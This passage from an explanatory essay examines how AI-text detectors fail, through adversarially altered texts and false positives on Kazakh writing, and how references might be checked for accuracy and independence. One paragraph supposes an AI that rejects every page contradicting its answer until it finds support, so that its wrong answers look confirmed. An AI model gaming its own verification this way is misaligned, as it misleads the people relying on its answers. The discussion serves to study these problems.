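Detectors can also inherit errors from shared training data. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) examined a detector trained on data with telltale flaws. The detector was 99.9% accurate on ordinary texts but only 12.1% accurate on human texts that the researchers had altered to exploit what it had learned. Another detector trained on the same data could fail in the same way.

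Several detectors may also be unsuited to the same language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of human-written passages and another flagged 25.5%. A third flagged 79.6% of human-written essays. A page that several of these detectors flag could easily be human-written. Kazakh text does contain usable signs of AI, since a simple statistical model trained on features such as sentence length and punctuation had an AUROC of 0.979.

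References are least independent of AI when an AI system judges the references for its own answers. General-purpose models are good at recognising AI text on average across many writers, but a model may still be weak at recognising its own writing, which is the text most likely to share its errors.

Letting the AI judge accuracy as well would be worse. If it rejects every page that contradicts its answer and keeps searching until one passes, it will eventually find support for all its answers, including the 10% that are wrong.

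### Checking accuracy directly

If the aim is to catch errors, it may seem better to check whether each reference is true, regardless of whether a human or an AI wrote it. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues for this approach to reports of software security flaws. A hurried human analyst can write a worthless report, and an AI's analysis is useful if it survives independent verification, so detectors cannot tell useful reports from worthless ones.

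This argument is strongest where a claim can be checked without relying on anyone's account. The origin of the text hardly matters when a programmer can run code to see whether a reported flaw exists, or when a reader can redo a calculation.

Checking whether a cited paper exists is nearly as simple. The Next Web reports on an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. This check can catch errors in both human and AI writing, and rewording the text does not hide them. But it relies on an index of real papers, and it cannot show that a real paper supports the claim it is cited for.

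Checking many other facts means consulting another source, which may have copied the same error. If confirming the second source requires a third, the third may not be independent either. Wikipedia's editors face this problem whenever they restore a passage, because the page it cites could be AI-written.

An AI can sometimes recognise a false page without consulting another source. Yu and colleagues also created misleading articles by replacing correct names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. When these articles made up two-thirds of the collection, a search system that ranked pages by matching words gave them 19% of the top ten places, while a language model gave them about 0.1%. The same model had given accurate AI-written articles 80% of the places, so it was not simply rejecting AI text.

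However, the questions came from an established public test set, so the model may already have known many of the answers. It would know less about last week's news, and its knowledge doesn't help it catch errors that it shares with the page.

An origin filter can quickly remove many pages that might repeat the AI's claims. An accuracy check that traces the remaining claims back to their evidence can show which pages are independent of each other. To check the newspaper's €40 million figure for the bridge, that would mean finding the construction contract or the public accounts, since a second news story may have taken the figure from the first.
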